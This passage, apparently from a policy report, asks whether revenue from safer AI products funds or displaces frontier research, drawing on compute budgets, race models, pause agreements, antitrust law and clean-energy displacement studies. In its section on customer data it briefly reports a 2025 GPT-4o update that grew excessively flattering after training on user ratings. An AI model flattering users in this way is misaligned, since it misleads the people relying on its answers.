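| Training and research | \$4.0 billion | \$8 billion |
| Serving users | \$1.8 billion | \$8.7 billion |
| Research share | 69% | 48% |

The 2025 column combines estimates that Epoch made for different purposes, so the \$8 billion for research could easily be off by a couple of billion. The rise in research spending is more certain. For research spending to have fallen below its 2024 level, OpenAI's whole 2025 computing budget would have had to be less than \$12.7 billion, and the 2026 budget would then be four times as large instead of three. For research spending to shrink in 2026, its share of the budget would have to drop below about 16 percent.

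OpenAI's electrical capacity can be used to check whether its research computing grew, without estimating what share went to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Even if every chip had been doing research in 2023, OpenAI could have matched that research capacity with about 11 percent of its capacity two years later. The share needed would be smaller still because newer chips do more work per watt.

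OpenAI's research still depends heavily on investors, unlike Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats press reports of an audited statement showing 2025 revenue of \$13.07 billion and costs of \$34 billion, so revenue covered about 38 percent of costs. ChatGPT may have contributed more by attracting investment to cover the other 62 percent.

### What investors would have paid for anyway

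A rising research budget does not prove that products raised it, because the laboratory's accounts do not show what investors would have funded without them. The laboratory in the example above ends up with 144 research chips. If investors would have paid for 200 research chips had it sold nothing, the product reduced the total by 56. If they would have paid for only 90, the product added 54.

The neolabs give some idea of how much investors will fund without a product. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about \$8 billion with nothing to sell. Anthropic had used up a similar amount of investors' money, \$9 billion, by mid-2026, so it could plausibly have reached a similar level of spending without selling anything. It very probably couldn't have gone much further. Anthropic raised \$110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, just as its revenue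 took off.

Comparing one AI company with another is a poor way to judge what would have happened without AI products. If ChatGPT and Claude did not exist, investors might have put more money into laboratories like SSI, or governments might have funded the research. But ChatGPT's success is part of the reason investors are willing to give SSI \$8 billion, so the amount these laboratories have raised probably overstates what research would have received without AI products.

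### Customers' data

Products help research in ways besides providing revenue. The method OpenAI published in 2022 for training models to follow instructions used prompts that customers had typed into its commercial service. Researchers could not easily have invented such a varied collection of requests.

User data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

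This link is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and the company does not train on their data by default. Since 2025 it has trained on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allow it.

Rivals can also learn from a product by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, which they could not do if the laboratory kept its model to itself. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that some outside experts attribute much of this to such copying. That share would be as much as \$2.3 billion, and some of those sales would have helped other companies catch up.

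### Chips built for customers

Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare to an airline leasing aircraft before it has sold the seats. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can use idle chips for research, while an airline gets nothing from an empty seat.

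Switching computing power between serving customers and training models is fairly easy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to distribute its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, as in serving customers, is running a model many times, so anything that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes this kind of training cheaper.

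A drop in demand could speed up research for a while. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of its computing contracts by value. If sales fell short, it would still have to pay for most of the chips, and training a larger model might be the best remaining use for them. It could keep doing this only until its savings ran out.

### Coding agents

Coding agents both bring in money and speed up AI research. Claude Code started as an internal tool at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers use Codex. Every improvement that customers pay for is also available to the people building the next model, who usually get it first.

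Early evidence on how much AI tools speed up technical work is mixed. In August 2025, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were about 50 percent more productive. But people are bad at judging this. In a METR trial earlier that year, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them faster. Agents have improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to their effect in late 2026.

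Amdahl's law, from the trading example, limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If an agent makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 60 days. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 50 days. How long the experiments take depends on the supply of chips, which are also needed to serve customers, so a very popular coding agent could make researchers wait longer for experiments while speeding up their coding.

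An agent that helps design chips might eventually relieve that shortage. Sacra cites a report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, though nobody has published how much time this saves.

### When customers take chips from researchers

The displacement that OpenAI feared in 2019 does happen. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has said that OpenAI took computing away from research to meet demand for ChatGPT's image generator, which it launched in March 2025. The company shifted resources towards ChatGPT again during its "code red" later that year.

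Chips remain scarce. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. If customers' use of agents grows faster than 4.6-fold a year, developers have to turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from other uses, most obviously research.

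Anthropic faced this choice in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose by 47 percent, but its computing costs rose by 77 percent, mainly because it bought \$5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual prices. Strauss and O'Reilly give this as one of two main reasons that an operating profit of \$974 million became a loss of \$567 million. Anthropic could have saved much of that money by moving chips from research to serving customers. It may have moved some, but it was evidently willing to give up its profit to avoid moving more.

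Serving customers therefore seems to slow research for weeks or months, until new chips arrive. The income from those customers then pays for more chips than the company had before. In the first section's formula, $d$ may exceed $a$ within a quarter, but $a$ probably exceeds $d$ over two or three years.

### What buyers reward

Customers could redirect research even if they do not reduce it. A company that wants an agent to process invoices wants it to be cheap and dependable, and has little use for superintelligence. Many buyers were unhappy with the cost of AI in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI had not delivered the expected value. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would put cost efficiency ahead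 of new capabilities in Claude Code, at least in the near term.

Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about \$600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. But cheaper AI can finance more research if people use enough of it, and Anthropic also charges five times as much per word for its more capable Fable 5.1 model as for Sonnet 5.5. Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work to whichever performs better after each release. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. A developer that neglects frontier research can evidently lose customers within months.

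Even customers' demand for reliability does not clearly favour safer research. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. When a developer makes an agent more dependable for customers, it also gains an agent that can work alone on much longer tasks, including tasks in AI research.

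New shareholders will not have much say over Anthropic's research budget, even if they would prefer profits to expensive research. The company's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust chooses four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders who dislike the budget can sell their shares but cannot vote it down.

### The figures that would show displacement

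To show that products displace frontier research, a developer would have to publish at least these figures for several years:

- the chip-hours it used for research, since dollar figures also change with the price of chips;
- how it divided those hours between larger models, automated research, cheaper serving and safety;
- how much research computing it had planned before it knew how well its products would sell.

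The last of these would help most. If unexpectedly strong sales led a company to do less frontier research than planned, and it had not caught up after 18 months, when new chips should have arrived, that would be good evidence of displacement. If research exceeded the plan once the new chips were running, product sales would have financed the extra research. A temporary dip proves little and can have other causes, such as the safety concerns that led Anthropic to delay its next training run.

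No developer's accounts show all this. OpenAI's split between research and serving is known only from estimates and press reports. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's filing omits how much text and other data its models process for customers, and how much of the computing capacity it has ordered is running. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come closer, because they reported their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. But a research total does not separate spending on larger models from spending on cheaper ones, or show what either company would have spent without customers.

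Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require standard figures from AI companies, as it does from oil producers. The measures they propose are meant for investors and cover sales, costs and the use of computing capacity. Regulators would have to ask separately how companies divide their research, and companies would probably resist because the answer would reveal to rivals what they were working on.

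## Competition between developers and the limits of restraint by one

When one developer drops a dangerous project, its rivals may have good reasons to take it up. The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler worked. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

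Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is $c - s$, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

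Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon / \mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

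$$s = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
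| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers today can compare their released models within days, so they are probably closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities.

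Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

The most useful quantity for the substitution argument is $\mu$, because when it is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, and the risk falls in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. A safe design that was nearly as fast to build as a dangerous one, as Bengio hopes Scientist AI will be, would reduce that advantage even if no team left the race.

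### One careful team

The same model can show what one team achieves by holding back alone, although Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case. Suppose that, in the top row of the table with $e = 1$, one team publicly commits to complete safety.

In a race between two teams, the other team then doesn't have to take as many risks to win, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The careful team's own chance of winning without a disaster also rises, from 25 to 33 percent. In a race between five teams, the careful team almost never wins and the other four go on racing one another, so the risk falls only from 80 to 75 percent.

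Restraint by one team therefore helps a lot in a race between two teams but very little in a race among five. It also has to be credible, because once the rival has relaxed, the careful team could improve its prospects by quietly cutting its precautions. Companies do go back on such commitments. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

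### Two products and one developer

The race in this model has a single prize, but real developers also sell safer products along the way. A small example of this report's own shows when those products can keep a developer out of the race. A safe product earns 1, and a dangerous product earns 5 for whoever builds it first. A developer with a one-half chance of being first therefore expects 2.5 from the dangerous product.

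| | Safe product earns 1 | Safe product earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe product only | 1 | 3 |
| Dangerous product only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 3.5 | 5.5 |

A developer that must choose between the two products builds the dangerous one when the safe one earns 1, but switches when the safe one's earnings rise to 3, so the substitution argument holds in this case.

If the developer can sell the safe product while it pursues the dangerous one, it earns the same from the safe product either way, so those earnings give it no reason to stop. Pursuing the dangerous product adds 2.5 whether the safe one earns 1, 3 or 100. The leading developers are in this position, which helps explain why they still pursue dangerous products even though their assistants are very successful.

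The cancellation is not quite complete when chips are scarce. Suppose the dangerous project takes chips away from customers and costs the developer 10 percent of the sales of its safe product. Staying out would then be more profitable only if the safe product earned more than 25, ten times what the developer expects from the dangerous one.

A rival can also make restraint the worse option for a developer that must choose between the safe product and the dangerous one. If the developer stays out of the race and the rival's dangerous product takes two-thirds of the safe product's customers, the safe product earns 1 instead of 3, and the developer is again better off racing.

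Fear of catastrophe can cancel out in the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, presents a model in which competitors race however large the disaster that would hit them all. This contradicts the common intuition that a large enough disaster must eventually deter them. A developer that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway cannot avoid it by staying out of the race.

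The main question is whether the rival would go ahead regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption for countries. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that holds back may lower the chance of disaster instead of merely losing the race. The two-team calculation above supports that view, but the five-team one supports it much less.

### When slow adoption is best

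Even without a race, firms may adopt a risky technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, compare what firms would do with what would be best for society. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case every sector that has adopted it suffers damage and some cannot switch back.

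Waiting is valuable because people learn from it. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and assumes that a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8 percent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 percent.

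A sector should switch when

$$\text{extra output now} > \text{current rate of disaster} \times \text{chance of being stuck} \times \text{loss if stuck}$$

The loss includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. In the example, a sector has a 50 percent chance of being stuck, and the damage is between one and five times its output. The least harmful sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow, slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

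If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The wait is longer because in this model a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time.

Firms move faster than this because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of firms that count the square root of the true damage, so a harm of 4 counts as 2. Their formulas then give full adoption after roughly 30 years instead of about 40, and after roughly 40 instead of almost 60. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the social media platforms that use it.

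The model contains a formal version of the substitution argument. If the old, safe technology improves faster, sectors adopt the new, dangerous one later, whether private firms or an ideal planner makes the choice. But each sector in the model has to use one technology or the other, like the developer that must choose between two products. The result also concerns adoption by businesses that use AI, and developers may build a technology for years before anyone adopts it.

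Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. Since a government may not know enough to set so many taxes, they also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology, though they list this among the questions for later work. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because using it can reveal dangers that nobody would otherwise have found.

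### Anthropic's six-week delay

In 2022 Anthropic unilaterally delayed the public release of its first Claude model by about six months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began before Claude was public.

A better-documented case came in November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give staff time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei was prepared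 to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The group's modelling puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

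The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The forecasters compare when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay. Many inputs are very uncertain, so the results vary widely and the forecasters report the median.

The loss of two or three days is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run and not its research. Its staff could still run experiments with help from existing models, and the run that starts in January can presumably use whatever they discover in the meantime. Anthropic would lose two or three days, about 6 percent of six weeks, if the missing model would have made its research about 6 percent faster for the whole six weeks.

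Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things, so both could be right. Amodei compared the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half that lead. Lifland compared the delay with the time until somebody builds dangerous AI, which one developer's delay hardly changes. A developer that holds back alone can therefore lose much of its lead for very little public benefit.

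It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect a disaster for the company, though they were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's plan.

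Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that announcing a sham pause would be reckless, because an employee would probably expose it.

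### A shorter wait that does more

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. If the company keeps doing this, it should slow progress more than a six-week delay would, because the wait recurs with every new model and keeps the best model out of the work of building the next one. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

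Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", which is much longer than either delay.

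The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, he calculates, the waits for six more generations of models would give humanity only 84 extra days.

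Amodei expects a different benefit from acting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy responsible practices to win over staff and customers. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If rivals copied the 14-day wait for this reason, its effect could spread well beyond Anthropic.

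He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and does not think Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify this. A practice that helps with recruiting is also likely to spread more easily than one that makes a company lose its place in the race.

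### China's AI Plus plan

American developers often cite China as a reason not to slow down, but the Chinese government has put unusual emphasis on applying AI. Its cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, in areas including industry, consumer goods and public services. China should therefore be a good place to look for evidence of whether useful applications displace frontier research.

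However, the plan does not require a choice between the two. It also calls for more basic research, new model architectures and more computing power, and its first listed area is the use of AI in science. Chinese companies have not lowered their ambitions either. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and a few weeks after the plan appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence.

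Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic, which favours strict export controls and competes with Chinese developers, says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power because of American chips and the controls on them. A shortage of chips would hold back Chinese research with or without AI Plus, so even the gap between models should not be attributed to the plan.

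Because of the chip shortage, AI Plus could displace some research for a while, as demand for ChatGPT did at OpenAI. I know of no figures showing how Chinese developers divided their chips before and after August 2025. On the available evidence, AI Plus has increased demand for AI without visibly reducing the pursuit of more advanced systems.

China's emphasis on applications may matter more for its effect on what Americans believe. If Chinese leaders mostly want AI in factories and hospitals, the United States has less reason to rush. *Against racing to AGI* implies that American haste could lead them to change their priorities.

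### Agreements and antitrust law

Developers could avoid most of the cost of restraint by slowing down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, sets out how this might work:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
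4. The developers study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when the precautions are good enough.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. After Amodei called for slower progress that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed.

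This agreement led to a lawsuit almost immediately. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then get less and pay more. A joint pause for safety can look very similar to such an agreement from outside, and companies could use one as cover for keeping prices high.

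Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies can generally share safety research and decide on their own to slow down without breaking antitrust law. The legal risk begins when one company promises to wait if another does. Developers are therefore free to act alone, as Anthropic did in November with almost no effect on the arrival of dangerous AI, but the law makes them nervous about acting jointly, which might have a larger effect. Guidance could help by explaining which joint precautions are acceptable, though a shared delay would probably be the hardest to approve.

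Another kind of agreement would reduce the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model and considers companies that promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. In the two-product example, a developer that had to give away 4 of the 5 it might win would expect only 0.5 from the dangerous product, less than the safe product earns. But a developer that can pursue both would still gain 0.5 from the dangerous product, so the clause would keep it out of the race only if the dangerous project cost more than 0.5.

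### Rules that bind every developer

A law avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with one another. In the five-team race where no team knows its own or any other team's capability and $e = 1$, a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.8 would also cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 percent. Every team's score would fall by the same amount, so the most capable team would still win. A developer can therefore sensibly ask for rules that it will not follow alone.

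Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and give the government powers to control the pace of frontier development. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and existing liability for harm would remain. Lifland supports much of this but would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities. A cap would also limit the kind of research that continued during Anthropic's delay.

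Rules for the largest companies do not restrain smaller ones. California's SB 53, which requires the biggest developers to publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below \$500 million. Amodei has defended the exemption as protection for start-ups, and he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. This counters the suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep newcomers out, but it also means that a neolab with billions of dollars from investors but no product could be exempt from a rule based on revenue. Amodei says some of the rules he has favoured use a threshold based on training spending, which would cover more of these labs.

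National rules also do not cover foreign developers. Amodei estimates that American companies could slow down by at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese companies caught up, unless China slowed down too or had even fewer chips. He rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he supports talks with China and has welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume it only if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

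## When safer technologies displaced dangerous ones in other industries

Some attempts in other industries to replace a dangerous product with a safer one have run long enough to measure the results. Clean energy competed for decades with fossil fuels while few laws limited their use. Refrigerants that destroy ozone gave way to safer ones under a treaty that eventually bound every country. In nuclear power, one early reactor design displaced its rivals before anyone knew which was best, an example of lock-in.

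### Clean energy and fossil fuels

Energy analysts often assume that each unit of electricity from a dam or wind turbine replaces a unit from coal, oil or gas. The sociologist Richard York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, tested this with World Bank data on 132 countries from 1960 to 2009. His study appeared in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. It uses regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other influences fixed. In simplified form,

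$$F = \beta \times N + \text{effect of income} + \text{country effect} + \text{year effect}$$

$F$ is a country's fossil electricity per person in one year, and $N$ is its electricity per person from all other sources. The country effect covers lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect covers conditions that all countries share, such as world energy prices. If $\beta$ is −1, each extra unit of non-fossil electricity is associated with one less unit of fossil electricity, and if $\beta$ is 0, it is associated with no change in fossil electricity.

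The table shows how many units of fossil energy each unit of an alternative displaced. The second column also controls for how urban and industrial each country was and for the age makeup of its population.

| | Controlling for income | With the extra controls |
|---|---|---|
| All energy | 0.128 | 0.219 |
| All electricity | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Nuclear electricity | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| Hydropower | 0.099 | 0.086 |
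| Other renewable electricity | no significant effect | no significant effect |

At a rate of 0.089, a country had to generate more than 11 kilowatt-hours from other sources to avoid one from fossil fuels. York found no significant difference between decades, or between richer and poorer countries. He thought existing infrastructure and the power of the fossil fuel industry were partly responsible for the low rate. He concluded that suppressing fossil fuels directly, for instance with a carbon tax, would probably work much better than just adding alternatives.

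Many versions of the substitution argument would fail at a rate as low as 0.089. The break-even rate in the first section's example was 0.1, so overall risk would rise slightly at this rate even if the safer system did nothing to advance the dangerous one.

### Why later estimates vary

York's method can understate displacement when demand is growing. Suppose new factories need 10 units of electricity, and a country supplies 5 from a dam and 5 from coal. Without the dam it would have burned coal for all 10, so the dam displaced 5 units. But because hydropower and coal rose together, the regression will show little displacement unless the controls capture all of the factories' demand. *Investments in Renewables and Impact on Global Fossil Fuel Trade*, a working paper from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, uses a method meant to avoid this error. It predicts each country's renewable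 generation from its natural potential and the worldwide trend, which local demand hardly affects.

York's data also ended before wind and solar power were large. He warned that renewables other than hydropower made up less than 4 percent of non-fossil energy, too little to judge with confidence. Displacement does seem to depend on scale. In *Displacement efficiency of alternative energy and trans-provincial imported electricity in China*, Hu and Cheng (2017) found that each unit of alternative energy in China displaced 0.231 units of fossil electricity between 1995 and 2014, about twice the global rate they calculated for nearly the same years. In four of the country's six regional grids, the rate was between 0.49 and 0.89. In the other two, where alternatives supplied less than 8 percent of electricity, they found no significant displacement. Hu and Cheng suspect a threshold at a share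 of about 10 percent, though six grids are too few to establish one.

Findings of near-perfect displacement can partly result from how researchers measure it. *Decarbonizing energy* (Karlilar Pata and Balcilar, 2024) studied 36 mostly rich countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that displacing 1 percent of fossil fuels took an average increase of 1.15 percent in renewable capacity. But it measured each source's share of total generating capacity. If a country with 80 units of fossil capacity and 20 of renewables adds another 100 of renewables, the fossil share falls from 80 to 40 percent even if no power station closes. *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (Sikirica, 2024) covered 146 countries from 1960 to 2021 and found only partial displacement.

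Studies of individual grids can find much more displacement. In California, solar and wind power achieve 91.3 and 95.0 percent of the expected emissions cuts, according to *What are the real implications for CO2 as generation from renewables increases?* (2024). This is compatible with York's result. When the sun comes out, customers use about as much electricity as before, so another power station has to produce less. Over decades, however, cheap power attracts new uses, and companies decide which power stations to build and which to close. A safer AI product could likewise take a particular job from a riskier one today without changing how many riskier systems companies build over the next ten years.

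Some new technologies are worth having even though they displace nothing. The BBC's *Fossil fuels* gives the example of renewable power in rural areas that had no connection to a grid. Similarly, an AI tutor could benefit a child whose family could never have paid for a tutor.

### Fossil generation in 2025

Ember, an energy think tank, reports in its *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) that clean electricity generation rose by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025 while demand rose by 849, so fossil generation fell by 38, or 0.2 percent. Earlier declines had followed economic crises or other one-off shocks. According to Lempriere's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (2026), Ember considers this the first decline caused by the growth of clean power itself.

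These figures give very different displacement rates depending on the baseline. Fossil generation fell by only 38 terawatt-hours from the year before, about 4 percent of the 887 terawatt-hours of added clean power. But if power stations would otherwise have burned more fuel to meet all the new demand, clean power displaced the full 887. The true rate is somewhere in between, because some of the demand would not have appeared without cheap solar power. Whatever the rate, the harm depends on how much fuel power stations burned, which barely changed.

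The decline was also uneven and may not last. Fossil generation fell by 56 terawatt-hours in China and 52 in India, so it rose by about 70 in the rest of the world. India had strong hydropower that year and unusually slow growth in demand. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the International Energy Agency forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and emissions from power stations will rise by about 1 percent. The war in the Middle East had pushed up gas prices, and several countries switched back to coal.

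Electricity is only part of the energy people use. Ember estimates that electric vehicles saved 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. Yet coal use rose by 6 percent, oil by 9 percent and gas by 21 percent over a decade in which wind and solar power grew fivefold, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026).

Solar power needed a lot of public help. Sandberg notes that its price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. But somebody has to buy the expensive early panels, and the economist Matt Clancy describes a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which private buyers never do. In the model, companies improve whichever technology has the larger market, so fossil fuels keep getting better and clean energy falls further behind. A carbon tax and research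 subsidies can reverse this, and the government may be able to withdraw them once clean energy is the better product. Clancy suggests a similar policy for AI, which would shrink the market for unaligned systems and subsidise alignment research. Waiting makes the policy more expensive because the gap keeps growing.

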